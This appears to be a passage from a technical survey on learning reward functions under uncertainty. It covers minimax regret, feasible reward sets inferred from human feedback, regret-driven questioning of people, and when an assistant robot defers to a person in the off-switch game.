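The ideal of an equal say also fits reward learning poorly. People have a claim to an equal say, and there may be a case for giving moral theories one too, but candidate reward functions are rival hypotheses about one person. She might care a great deal about the choice if one hypothesis is right and hardly at all if another is. Equalising the candidates' variances assumes there is no such difference. Where possible, it seems better to set the scale using something we have independent reason to think matters equally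 under every candidate, such as an hour of the person's time. Where nothing like that exists, the designer should at least check whether the recommended option changes under other plausible scales.

### Options that nobody chooses

Even with an agreed scale, adding an option can switch minimax regret's recommendation from one existing option to another. With the original returns for f, g and h, adding a policy m that returns −1 under candidate 1 and 1.8 under candidate 2 raises the best return under candidate 2 from 1 to 1.8. The largest regrets become 1.8 for f, 1 for g, 1.4 for h and 2 for m, so the rule switches from h to g.

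This resembles switching an order from chicken to beef on hearing that the kitchen also has fish. Defenders reply that the new option isn't irrelevant. *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (Nehring, 2009) argues that robust choice inherently depends on context and may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) even treats such violations as the behavioural sign that a person perceives her probabilities as ambiguous. In the example, m shows that much more is at stake under candidate 2 than anyone had realised, which is a reason to move towards a policy that does well under that candidate.

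Under Puppe and Schlag's axioms for minimax regret, adding an option can change the ranking of the others only if it is the single best option in some state. A dominated option can't change the ranking because it never raises the best available return.

The reply explains why a person might respond to m, but it is less reassuring when the agent is a machine. Someone could manipulate the agent into choosing g by adding m to its menu. An engineer might also change a robot's ordinary behaviour by accident, by giving it a new ability that it never uses.

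### Plans and later choices

An option's worst case doesn't depend on what else is available, so maximin avoids this objection, but it gives up the full independence axiom. Puppe and Schlag derive maximin from complete independence of the menu and Gilboa and Schmeidler's weak axiom about mixtures. Minimax regret follows from the full independence axiom and a weaker condition on menus.

Giving up full independence can lead an agent to abandon its own plans when choices come in sequence. Suppose an agent using maximin gets policy g if a fair coin lands tails and chooses between f and h if it lands heads. Before the toss, planning to choose f has an expected return of 0.5 under both candidates, while planning to choose h has an expected return of 0.2 under candidate 1 and 0.7 under candidate 2. The agent therefore plans to choose f. But if the coin lands heads, f returns 0 under candidate 2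 while h returns 0.4 under both, so the agent switches to h, even though it has learned nothing about the rewards.

Teddy Seidenfeld has long argued that such incoherence counts against rules that rank every option but violate independence. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues raise the same objection to maximin.

Evidence can produce the conflict too. With a single prior, an agent makes the same choices whether it plans in advance or waits to update. *On the Suboptimality of the Generalized Bayes Rule and Robust Bayesian Procedures* (Augustin, 2003) shows that the choices can differ when the agent applies maximin to a class of priors. In a version of its counterexample for the courier, p could be anything between 0 and 1, and the robot's traffic camera is right 60% of the time. Planning in advance to follow the camera guarantees an expected value of 0.6. If the robot waits to update, no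 reading narrows a range that wide, so each road on its own might still be worth almost nothing. The robot then ignores the camera and tosses a coin, which guarantees 0.5.

Information can even leave the agent worse off. In an example from Grünwald and Halpern, an agent must predict a quantity that equals 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise. It first observes a signal whose connection to the quantity is completely unknown. The best advance plan is to ignore the signal and predict 1, which is wrong a third of the time. After either signal, though, the probability of a 1 could be anything from 0 to 1, so an agent that updates before choosing a prediction guesses at random and is wrong half the time. Statisticians use the term "dilation" for this widening of the range of possible probabilities.

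Grünwald and Halpern explain the conflict by imagining an opponent who picks the worst distribution in the class. The advance plan is right if the opponent must pick before seeing the signal, and updating first is right if the opponent can pick afterwards. Augustin thinks there are sound arguments both for judging whole plans and for judging only the situation that has arisen, and doesn't choose between them.

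For uncertain rewards, the case for planning looks stronger. A person's values don't depend on how a coin lands, so there is no reason to guard against an opponent who can change them after the toss. Once the coin has landed heads, the plan loses part of its guarantee, which relied on what g would have returned after tails. But if the same situation comes up many times, an agent that keeps choosing f after heads averages about 0.5 whichever candidate is right, while one that keeps switching to h averages only 0.2 if candidate 1 is right.

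However, planning in advance takes a lot of computation, as Jaffray noted. With two roads and 20 possible camera readings, there are 2²⁰ plans, or about a million, not counting those that involve a coin flip.

The conflict disappears if the class is what Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider call rectangular, meaning that it contains every combination of one member's probabilities for the readings with posteriors from any members, possibly a different member for each reading. But making the courier's class rectangular would add distributions in which the camera is almost always wrong. Following the camera would then guarantee almost nothing, and the robot would plan from the start to toss a coin.

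## How human feedback produces a class of reward functions

The courier's owner could state a range for the value of a late delivery, but a system that learns from people usually has to infer the range from what they do and say. Lazzati and Metelli's general method treats each piece of feedback as a constraint on the true reward function and keeps every reward function that satisfies all the constraints. These functions form the feasible set, which can serve as the candidate class in a robust analysis.

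### Feedback as constraints

Write J(π, r) for the expected return of policy π under reward function r, and J*(r) for the highest expected return that any policy achieves under r. A trajectory ω is a record of the states an agent visited and the actions it took, and G(ω, r) is its total reward. Common kinds of feedback then become these constraints:

| Feedback | Constraint on r |
|---|---|
| An optimal expert demonstrates π | J(π, r) = J*(r) |
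| An expert who loses at most t demonstrates π | J(π, r) ≥ J*(r) − t |
| Hard preference: ω₂ is at least as good as ω₁ | G(ω₁, r) ≤ G(ω₂, r) |
| Noisy preference: a person picks ω₁ over ω₂ a fraction q of the time | q = exp(G(ω₁, r)) / [exp(G(ω₁, r)) + exp(G(ω₂, r))] |

Noisy preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, which is the Boltzmann model applied to two options, here with β = 1. If q is the probability of preferring ω₁ to ω₂, then G(ω₁, r) − G(ω₂, r) = ln(q / (1 − q)). So if we know q, a noisy preference determines the exact difference in total reward, while a hard preference determines only which total is higher.

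Many other kinds of feedback can be treated the same way. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) gives constraints for six of them, including ratings and corrections. Lazzati and Metelli add comparisons between policies, such as when someone watches recordings of two drivers and says who drives better.

The booking program can combine several of these constraints to narrow b, the value of a month in Bangkok on the scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, so b is at most 1. Suppose she once chose between the same two three-month plans herself, and took the Bangkok plan, which returns 2.71b, over the Cardiff plan, which returns 1.71. If she chose optimally, b is at least 0.63. If her choice might have returned up to 0.2 less than the best plan, 2.71b only has to reach 1.51, so b is at least 0.56. This weaker constraint and her stated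 preference together put b between 0.56 and 1.

Suppose instead that the program asks her to compare Cardiff and Bangkok many times, and she picks Cardiff 62% of the time. With β = 5, this implies that b is 0.90, so the program should book Bangkok. With β = 1, the same answers imply that b is 0.51, so the program should book Cardiff. Noisy preferences therefore look precise partly because of the assumption about how people make mistakes.

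Each constraint in the table allows a convex set of reward functions. The two kinds of preference constraint are linear in r. For the expert constraints, J*(r) is the maximum of many linear functions, so the expert's shortfall J*(r) − J(π, r) is convex in r, and the reward functions that keep it below a limit form a convex set. The intersection of these sets is also convex, so any weighted average of feasible reward functions is feasible. Convexity is one of the conditions under which Walley's and Levi's rules keep the same options.

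With a hard constraint, one mistaken answer can permanently rule out the true reward function. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) instead uses the Boltzmann model to give each possible choice a probability, so a surprising answer makes a reward function less likely without eliminating it. But the designer then needs a value for β, and a prior to turn these probabilities into a posterior.

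### When another demonstration helps

Adding a constraint either shrinks the feasible set or leaves it unchanged. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, study when it shrinks the set. They assume several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared limit on how suboptimal they are. Rewards are non-negative and sum to 1 across all state-action pairs, and a policy's return is its average reward per step, with later steps discounted.

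Suppose the earlier demonstrators used a total of 20 state-action pairs. One reward function gives 1/20 to each of those pairs and zero to all others. Every earlier demonstrator earns 1/20 under it, which is the maximum possible, so it is feasible. A new demonstrator who spends 30% of the time on other pairs earns only 0.7/20, which is 0.015 below the maximum. If their declared limit is below 0.015, the new demonstration rules out this reward function. More generally, Kim and colleagues prove that the feasible set shrinks if the new limit is less than the share of time spent on new pairs divided by the number of old pairs.

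A demonstrator who does something new can be informative without being very good overall. Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the learned reward function. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. With a standard method that fits a single reward function to the pooled data, the shortfall dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550.

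They also trained a small language model on arithmetic problems, using five demonstrators who each knew one of five tools. The learned model ranked the correct response above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The standard method averaged 32%, below the 50% from a reward function that gives every response the same score.

These results measure only the reward function that the method selected from the feasible set. That set always includes some poor candidates, such as a constant reward function, which no demonstration can rule out because it makes every policy optimal. To avoid choosing a constant function, Kim and colleagues pick the reward function under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline policy known to be worse.

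### What unlimited feedback leaves open

If two reward functions lead a person to behave exactly the same way, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. This problem is called partial identifiability, and a constant reward is an extreme case of it.

A more surprising example is potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Give each state s any number Φ(s), and whenever the agent moves from s to s′, add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to its reward, where γ is the discount factor. Along a trajectory through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions are

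[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each positive term cancels the next negative one, leaving only −Φ(s₀). Every policy's return from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount, so the optimal behaviour stays the same, even though the rewards for individual steps may look completely different.

Skalse and colleagues work out what different kinds of feedback leave open even with unlimited data. They let the reward depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. These are some of their results:

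| Feedback | What unlimited data leave open |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy | Any change to the reward that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible next states |
| Noise-free comparisons of partial trajectories | The scale of the rewards, and in some environments much more |
| Boltzmann-noisy comparisons of partial trajectories | Only the rewards for transitions that can't happen |

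Noisy comparisons reveal more than noise-free ones because the frequency of mistakes shows how close two options are in value. This depends on knowing the exact form of the noise and on seeing each comparison many times.

Comparisons of complete responses, which developers use to train chatbots, leave more reward functions possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that under the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons reveal only differences in reward. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that they reveal the difference between two items only if comparisons link those items. If people compare travel answers with each other and recipes with each other, but never a travel answer with a recipe, then adding 10 to the reward of every recipe does not change the predicted result of any comparison they make.

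Disagreement between people creates another gap. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pairwise comparison splits 50–50 in both populations, so no number of such comparisons can distinguish them. Asking people for their favourite answer can, because nobody in the first population picks B, while a third of the second does. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general result by Qin and colleagues that identifying a mixture of preferences requires rankings of at least three responses.

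Collecting a different kind of feedback can therefore narrow the class of reward functions when more of the same feedback can't. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, try to learn both the average reward for a response and how much people disagree about it. They show that pairwise preferences alone can't identify both, but that adding two coarse labels on individual responses is enough to do so.

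More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that if each of two sources distinguishes some reward functions that the other can't, using both leaves less ambiguity about the reward function than using either alone. Within a single environment, however, most sources seem to leave similar ambiguities. Data from several environments may help more, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* selects feedback across environments for this reason.

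### When ambiguity matters

Skalse and colleagues count the ambiguity in a source of feedback as harmless for a given use if any two reward functions that produce the same feedback also give the same result in that use. Most of the sources they study pass this test when the use is finding an optimal policy in the environment where the feedback came from. Noise-free comparisons fail because, like the traveller's ranking of three cities, they reveal only an order, which isn't enough when outcomes depend on chance.

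Ambiguity about the reward that is harmless in one environment can matter in another. Suppose a robot arm lifts a cup successfully half the time and drops it the other half, and demonstrations show that trying to lift the cup has an average reward of 0.5. The reward could be 1 for lifting and 0 for dropping, or the other way round. The original arm gets the same average either way, but a better arm that never drops the cup would get 1 under the first reward and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of feedback, if the reward can depend on the next state, the learned reward can take any value wherever an action has different effects in the new environment.

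Lazzati and Metelli argue that this yes-or-no test is too strict. A simplified version of their example has two feasible reward functions. Action 1 returns 1 under the first and 0.9 under the second, while action 2 returns 0 under the first and 1 under the second. The feedback fails the test because the two reward functions have different best actions. But an agent that always takes action 1 loses at most 0.1, which may be acceptable.

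They also mistakenly suggest that mixing the two actions equally would be better. An equal mixture loses 0.5 under the first reward function. The mixture with the smallest worst-case loss takes action 2 only one time in eleven and loses about 0.09 under either reward function.

### Worst-case return and worst-case regret

To say how much ambiguity matters, we first have to choose a loss, which measures how badly a decision turns out under each reward function. Judging each policy by its lowest return, as maximin does, fails completely when the feedback consists of demonstrations, although it is the obvious choice for a worst-case analysis.

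The zero reward function gives 0 to every state and action. Every policy is optimal under it, so it fits any demonstration by an optimal expert. It also fits any hard preference, because it gives all trajectories the same total. Lazzati and Metelli limit rewards to between 0 and 1, so no policy's return can be negative. If the feasible set contains the zero reward, every policy has a worst-case return of 0, and the expert's policy ties with the most incompetent one under maximin. Allowing rewards as low as −1 doesn't help, because a constant reward of −1 then fits the same demonstrations and gives every policy the lowest possible return.

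Regret avoids this problem because every policy has zero regret under the zero reward, so that reward never determines a policy's largest regret. The expert's policy has zero regret under every feasible reward function, since the feasible set contains only reward functions that make that policy optimal. A learner in the same environment can therefore minimise its largest regret by copying the expert. Other policies generally have positive regret under some feasible reward function.

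The zero reward also shows the danger of picking arbitrarily among the reward functions that fit. Lazzati and Metelli describe a case where the demonstrated policy earns the maximum possible return and another policy earns nothing. The zero reward scores both policies equally, so a program that picks it from the feasible set may choose the policy that earns nothing.

Some constraints exclude the zero reward. A noisy preference with q different from 0.5 excludes it because the two trajectories must then have different total rewards. In the booking example, setting Amsterdam to 0 and Cardiff to 1 also excludes it.

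Comparing regret across reward functions still requires a common scale. If an expert is optimal under one reward function, multiplying that function by a million keeps the expert optimal but makes every regret a million times larger. Lazzati and Metelli note in their later paper on averaging that without bounds on the rewards, the largest regret would be infinite. They add that it is unclear what bias a particular set of bounds introduces. Limiting every reward to between 0 and 1, for example, gives the most influence to candidates whose rewards vary across the whole range.

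### Measuring how uninformative feedback is

Let L(r, x) be the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward function. When the choice is a policy, L can be regret, and when it is an estimate of some quantity, L can be the size of the error. We don't know the true reward function r*, but if the feedback is correct, r* is in the feasible set F. For any choice x, it follows that

L(r*, x) ≤ max over r in F of L(r, x)

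The right-hand side doesn't depend on knowing r*. Lazzati and Metelli's robust choice is the x that makes it as small as possible:

I = min over x of [max over r in F of L(r, x)]

The uninformativeness of the feedback, I, is the smallest loss anyone can guarantee from the feedback alone. If I is too large, the designer has to get more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

The uninformativeness of feedback, I, depends on how the program will use it. For the traveller, b lies between 0.56 and 1. If the program has to choose between the same two three-month plans again and can't randomise, its largest possible regret is 0.2 with the Bangkok plan and 1 with the Cardiff plan, so it books Bangkok and I is 0.2. If it has to choose a single month in Cardiff or Bangkok, Cardiff is at least as good for every b in this range, so I is 0. If it has to estimate b, the best estimate is 0.78, which could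 be wrong by up to 0.22.

For the same reason, a small bound on regret for one set of options generally doesn't carry over to another. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes this, and adds that such a bound doesn't show that the system has learned the person's utility function.

A low value of I can also come from a strong assumption instead of good evidence. If the program assumes that the traveller chose her earlier plan optimally, the error bound for b falls from 0.22 to 0.18 without any new answers from her. The guarantee may be wrong if she did not choose that plan optimally.

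The robust choice may also be one that no feasible reward function would reliably lead a planner to select. In another of Lazzati and Metelli's examples, action 1 returns 1 under the first candidate reward function and 0 under the second, action 2 returns 0 and 1, and action 3 returns 0.5 under both. Action 3 has the smallest worst-case regret, 0.5. But a planner that optimises for either candidate never takes it, and under their average all three actions tie. Only a reward function outside the feasible set would make a planner choose action 3 every time. This suggests that searching for the best representative of the feasible set, as most reward-learning methods in effect do, can be the wrong approach.

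### Rob-ReL

Computing the robust choice of policy can be hard, because finding a policy's largest regret means maximising a convex function, which may have many separate peaks. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles the easier problem of estimating how much better one given policy is than another under the person's true reward function. It accepts demonstrations from nearly optimal experts and hard preferences between trajectories or between policies.

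The difference between the policies' expected returns is linear in r, because each return is a sum of rewards weighted by how often the policy visits each state-action pair. The algorithm uses this in four steps:

1. Estimate how often each policy visits each state-action pair by counting visits in recorded trajectories. For each demonstration, also explore its environment to learn how actions change the state, which is necessary for calculating J*(r). Preferences don't require this exploration.
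2. Find m, the smallest difference between the two policies' returns under any feasible reward function.
3. Find M, the largest difference.
4. Return the midpoint (m + M)/2 as the answer and half the gap, (M − m)/2, as the guaranteed error.

The midpoint is the robust choice because an estimate x can be too high by at most x − m and too low by at most M − x. Moving x in either direction reduces one of these errors and increases the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal.

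Finding m and finding M are both convex problems, so a search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Rob-ReL solves them by giving each constraint a penalty weight. At each step, it adjusts the reward function to improve the objective while accounting for these weights, then raises the weight of any constraint that the reward function violates. Its result is the average of the reward functions from all the steps.

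Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, the error is at most the true uninformativeness plus a small tolerance that the user chooses. The data and computation the method needs grow only polynomially with the number of states, actions and time steps, but the bound on the number of trajectories can still be large. Halving the tolerance quadruples it, and doubling the number of time steps multiplies it by about 32. More data allows a smaller tolerance but doesn't reduce the uninformativeness, which depends on what the feedback is about.

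The proof also requires at least one reward function that satisfies every constraint with some room to spare. This rules out treating an expert as exactly optimal, since nobody can do better than optimal, so the designer has to allow each expert some shortfall, however small. It also rules out feedback that two trajectories are equally good, which imposes two opposite constraints with no room between them.

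### Six pieces of feedback about a road

Lazzati and Metelli illustrate Rob-ReL with a simulated three-lane road with balls, squares and triangles on it. A person, Alice, values reaching a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The algorithm isn't given these numbers and has to estimate how much she prefers a policy that always steers right to one that always steers left, over five time steps. The true difference is 0.39.

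The feedback consists of one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories. The comparisons come with numerical margins, so they aren't simple statements about which option is better. These are the results:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Smallest difference under a feasible reward function | −0.62 |
| Largest difference | 1.02 |
| Rob-ReL's answer | 0.20 |
| Guaranteed error | 0.82 |
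| Actual error | 0.19 |
| Worst-case error from using an arbitrary feasible reward function | about 1.64 |

An arbitrary reward function could put the estimate at one end of the range when the truth is at the other, so its worst-case error is the full width of the range. The midpoint always halves that error, so the improvement from 1.64 to 0.82 isn't really an experimental finding. An arbitrary reward function could also have given a better answer than 0.20 by chance.

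The range is more informative. It includes 0, so the six pieces of feedback don't show which policy Alice prefers. The best estimate alone would have hidden this. If someone had to choose anyway, minimax regret would favour steering right, which is what Alice wants. Its largest regret is 0.62, compared with 1.02 for steering left.

This is a very small test, with three unknown numbers. Lazzati and Metelli generated the feedback to be consistent with Alice's true values, so it contained no mistakes. They also gave the algorithm the exact policies and the exact behaviour of the environment, so the test doesn't check the guarantee about learning from limited data. The experiment shows the optimisation works, since a brute-force search over a grid of reward functions gave similar values.

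Language models are much harder because their reward functions are neural networks, which generally makes the problems of finding m and M non-convex. Kim and colleagues' version for neural networks replaces the constraints with penalties, so the learned reward function may violate some constraints. It also returns a single reward function, without a range or a guaranteed bound on its error.

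## Asking people, or deferring to them, when the candidates disagree

Alice's six pieces of feedback didn't settle which of two driving policies she preferred. The natural next step is to ask her another question, ideally one whose answer could change the choice of policy. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) presents an algorithm, first published in 2009, for choosing such questions. It computes the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, then uses that calculation to pick the next question.

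### Computing a minimax-regret policy

A Markov decision process models a sequential problem using states, actions, the chances of moving between states, and rewards. Regan and Boutilier assume that the designer knows everything except the rewards, and that the rewards satisfy linear constraints, such as upper and lower limits on each reward.

If a policy has occupancy measure d and a rival policy has d′, the first policy's largest regret is

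max over r and d′ of Σ [d′(s, a) − d(s, a)] r(s, a)

and the minimax-regret policy is the one that makes this as small as possible. Occupancy measures are convenient here because the return is linear in d. So is the test of whether any policy could produce d at all: the discounted visits to each state have to equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow of visits from the states that lead to it.

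If the class were a short list of reward functions, a single linear program would find the answer, with one constraint per candidate. But separate limits on 50 rewards give the class 2⁵⁰ corners, or about 10¹⁵, and the largest regret could be at any of them. The algorithm therefore alternates between two smaller problems:

1. A master program finds the policy with the smallest largest regret against a short list of pairs, each made up of a reward function and a rival policy.
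2. An "adversary", which is just a second optimisation, takes that policy and searches the whole class for the reward function and rival that give it the most regret.
3. If the adversary finds nothing worse than the master program already allowed for, the policy is the answer. Otherwise the new pair goes on the list, and the master program runs again.

For example, policy f from earlier returns 1 under the first candidate reward and 0 under the second, g returns 0 and 1, and h returns 0.4 under both. The list is empty at first, so suppose the master program starts with f. The adversary adds the second candidate paired with g, which gives f a regret of 1. Against that pair alone, the master program's best choice is g. The adversary then adds the first candidate paired with f, and the regret is again 1. With both pairs on the list, the master program mixes f and g equally, for a regret of 0.5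 under each candidate. No other pair gives a higher regret, so the search ends.

The adversary's problem is the slow part because it multiplies unknown rewards by unknown visit frequencies. Regan and Boutilier rewrite it as a program with a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair, which is exact but practical only for small problems. Letting those variables take fractional values is much faster, and in their tests the error in minimax regret averaged well under 10%. However, the faster method gives only a lower limit on the minimax regret, so a designer who uses it loses the guarantee that made regret attractive.

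Dynamic programming would be faster still, and it works for maximin, but it can overstate regret because it lets the adversary choose a different reward function at each step. Suppose a month in Dublin is worth 0.7 to the traveller, a month in Bangkok is worth between 0.5 and 0.9, and we ignore discounting. She plans to spend a month in Bangkok and then a month in Dublin. If Bangkok is worth 0.5, two months in Dublin would have been better by 0.2, and if it is worth 0.9, two months in Bangkok would have been better by 0.2, so the plan's largest regret is 0.2. A month-by-month calculation would give 0.4, because the adversary could value Bangkok at 0.5 in the first month and 0.9 in the second, but no single value produces a regret that large.

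Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, cite a proof by Xu and Mannor that computing minimax-regret policies is NP-hard. This means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large problem, and one is unlikely to exist. Oh and Kim build on a second algorithm by Regan and Boutilier, which uses the fact that the adversary's best rival policy is always optimal for some reward function in the class. If we list all such policies in advance, the adversary only has to solve one linear program for each. Oh and Kim make the listing faster by using the fact that each policy is optimal in its own region of the space of reward functions. Their algorithm starts in one region and moves to neighbouring ones until it has visited them all. This was faster by orders of magnitude in their experiments, though the number of regions can be enormous.

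The most recent work, *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026), handles a finite list of candidates that may differ in their rewards, in how actions change the state, or in both. It restricts the search to policies that never randomise, proves that the problem is still NP-hard, and gives an exact algorithm. On 13 test problems with a five-minute limit, the algorithm proved its answer optimal in nine cases, compared with three for the best earlier exact method.

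In their results, the gain from the extra work over planning for the average of the candidates varied widely between problems. When only the costs were uncertain in a machine-maintenance problem, planning for the average gave a largest regret just 4% to 8% above the minimum. The largest regret was nearly three times the minimum in a taxi problem with uncertainty about how passengers behave.

Lutz and colleagues then allow several policies, assuming that someone will identify the true candidate just before the start and pick the most suitable policy. Going from one policy to two eliminated the regret in two of the test problems and reduced it substantially in the others. A reward learner could similarly prepare two policies and ask the person only which to use, which requires much less of them than a full account of what they value.

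### Which question to ask

Suppose the courier robot can't toss a coin. Minimax regret sends it on the detour, with a largest regret of 0.25. Before leaving, it can ask the owner whether v, the utility of a late delivery, is at least 0.6. These are the largest regrets before the question and after each answer:

| Option | Before asking | After "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
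| South | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Detour | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

After a "yes", the robot still takes the detour, but its largest regret is now 0.10. After a "no", it goes south, with a largest regret of 0.20. Asking whether v is at least 0.46 would be nearly useless, because after a "yes" the detour could still have a regret of 0.24.

Questions about v can't remove all the regret. If v is 0.5 or less, every option has a largest regret of at least 0.20, even if the owner states v exactly, because the robot still doesn't know which road is open. A traffic report that showed whether p was above or below 0.45 would let the robot limit its regret to 0.15 either way. If checking the traffic is as easy as asking the owner, the robot should check the traffic first.

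Regan and Boutilier call a question of the form "is this reward at least b?" a bound query. We can ask it as a lottery test like the traveller's, in which the courier's owner says whether they prefer a late delivery for certain or a 60% chance of a punctual delivery and a 40% chance of none. A ranking of outcomes lacks the information that the odds supply, and *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) proves that training a language model on rankings alone can leave it far from the best available model, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons.

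Each answer to a bound query moves one end of a reward's interval. Regan and Boutilier always set the bound b at the interval's midpoint, so either answer halves the interval. They compare two ways of choosing which reward to ask about. The simpler one picks the reward with the widest interval. Their current-solution strategy multiplies each interval's width by how often the minimax-regret policy, or the adversary's competing policy, visits that state-action pair, and picks the reward with the largest product. It doesn't select a reward that neither policy collects, because that reward can't affect the regret between them.

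They tested both strategies on 20 randomly generated problems, each with ten states and five actions, and therefore 50 unknown rewards. The current-solution strategy reduced the largest regret to zero in fewer than 100 questions on average. Its policies were already close to optimal after fewer than 50, but proving it took longer. By the end, the total width of the intervals was still 67.8% of its starting value, so the program could find a provably optimal policy while most of the uncertainty about the rewards remained. Always halving the widest interval cut the total width to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly.

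A second test was to divide computing resources between two servers, a problem with 900 state-action pairs. The largest regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the pairs. When the program planned by maximin and chose questions by the same strategy, its questions covered 68% of the pairs. After the very early stages, the regret-driven program had better worst-case returns than even the maximin programs, because its questions removed more of the uncertainty that mattered.

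### From simulated answers to real ones

In both tests, the true reward function supplied the answers, so they were never wrong. Real people, however, can make mistakes or stop answering. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* describes a study in which people compared possible outcomes of the US heart-transplant system on six measures, including the years of life gained per donor heart and the share of waiting patients who survive a year. The 26 people who finished answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. The others gave up after an average of 8.3 questions, so the results describe only people willing to finish.

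The researchers then asked each person ten more questions. The utility function learned from a person's earlier answers predicted 75.8% of the new ones, or 80% excluding questions where the person said the options were too close to call. Accuracy rose to 91.2% when errors of up to 0.1 in utility were counted as correct, so most of the wrong predictions were close calls. Treating every answer as a hard constraint would still be risky with respondents like these.

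In simulations, the study's algorithm needed fewer questions than a minimax-regret method to estimate the whole utility function accurately. But a regret-driven method saves questions by leaving parts of that function unknown. How much of the function to learn depends on whether the options will change. Regulators will want to evaluate transplant policies that nobody has designed yet, so learning the whole function is worth some extra questions, while a robot choosing among three routes needs to learn much less of it.

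Other recent methods pick the question with the highest information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward function. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, this criterion automatically directs questions to the features that a person's demonstrations left uncertain. The model also accounts for people paying more attention to some features than others when they answer. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) extends active questioning to reward functions that are neural networks. Tracking uncertainty about every parameter would take too much computation, so the method first trains on a few answers, finds the main directions in which the parameters moved, and tracks uncertainty only along those directions.

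Information gain is easier to compute than regret for models of this size, but by itself it doesn't distinguish uncertainty that could change the decision from uncertainty that couldn't. The current-solution strategy never had to remove 67.8% of the interval width, which suggests that choosing questions by information gain alone could waste a lot of them.

### Acting, deferring or doing nothing

A robot can propose an action and let the person decide, instead of asking about values. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) introduced a simple model of this, in which a robot can act at once or first give a person the chance to switch it off. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, rebuild the model so that the robot has to use the person's preferences to learn what she wants.

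Their assistance game begins with the person reporting some preferences between options. From these the robot forms a posterior over her utility function. It then considers replacing the current arrangement, o, with a new option, x. In one of their examples, a company's customer-service assistant considers whether to refund a customer at once or have the product sent back for inspection. The robot has three choices:

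- act, which means carrying out x immediately;
- do nothing, which leaves o in place;
- defer, which means letting the person either approve x or switch the robot off and keep o.

The robot's payoff is the person's own utility, so it defers only if it expects her to be better off as a result.

Suppose the courier robot has learned that p is 0.4, so going south is worth 0.6. Its posterior gives equal probability to the detour's value, v, being 0.45 or 0.7. The detour is worth 0.575 on average, so a robot acting alone should go south. If the robot defers to an owner who never makes mistakes, the owner chooses south when v is 0.45 and the detour when v is 0.7, for an average of 0.65, which is 0.05 more than the robot would get by acting alone.

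This holds in general when the person makes no mistakes. If the robot acts alone, the expected utility is max(E[u(x)], E[u(o)]). If it defers, the person picks the better option, so the expected utility is E[max(u(x), u(o))], which is never smaller. The two are equal if the robot is certain of her utilities.

Deferring is worth less when the person makes mistakes. If the courier's owner picks the wrong option a fraction e of the time, deferring is worth 0.65 − 0.125e, so it is still the better choice as long as e is below 40%. But a robot that is certain of v already knows which option it would choose, and it expects the owner to choose a worse one some of the time. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a robot never does best by deferring to someone who makes mistakes.

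If the robot replaces its posterior over v with the mean, 0.575, it will go south without asking, and will be wrong whenever v is really 0.7. It should decide whether to ask before it averages the candidate values. Many reward models output a single estimate, and an agent that treats that estimate as the true value has no reason to defer.

Benavoli and colleagues checked this in 1,000 simulations. In each, a robot learned from 30 error-prone preferences and then chose among the three actions. The version with only a point estimate never deferred. Three versions that tracked uncertainty, with different degrees of approximation, did defer, and their results were similar. This suggests that a rough measure of uncertainty is much better than none.

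Uncertainty is necessary here but not sufficient, because a robot will act alone, however unsure it is, if its owner is error-prone enough. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also notes that the robot's uncertainty and the person's rationality need to be in balance. The proof covers only robots that defer because they expect a better outcome from doing so. A designer could instead require approval for every delivery, although a robot certain of v would see only drawbacks in seeking approval.

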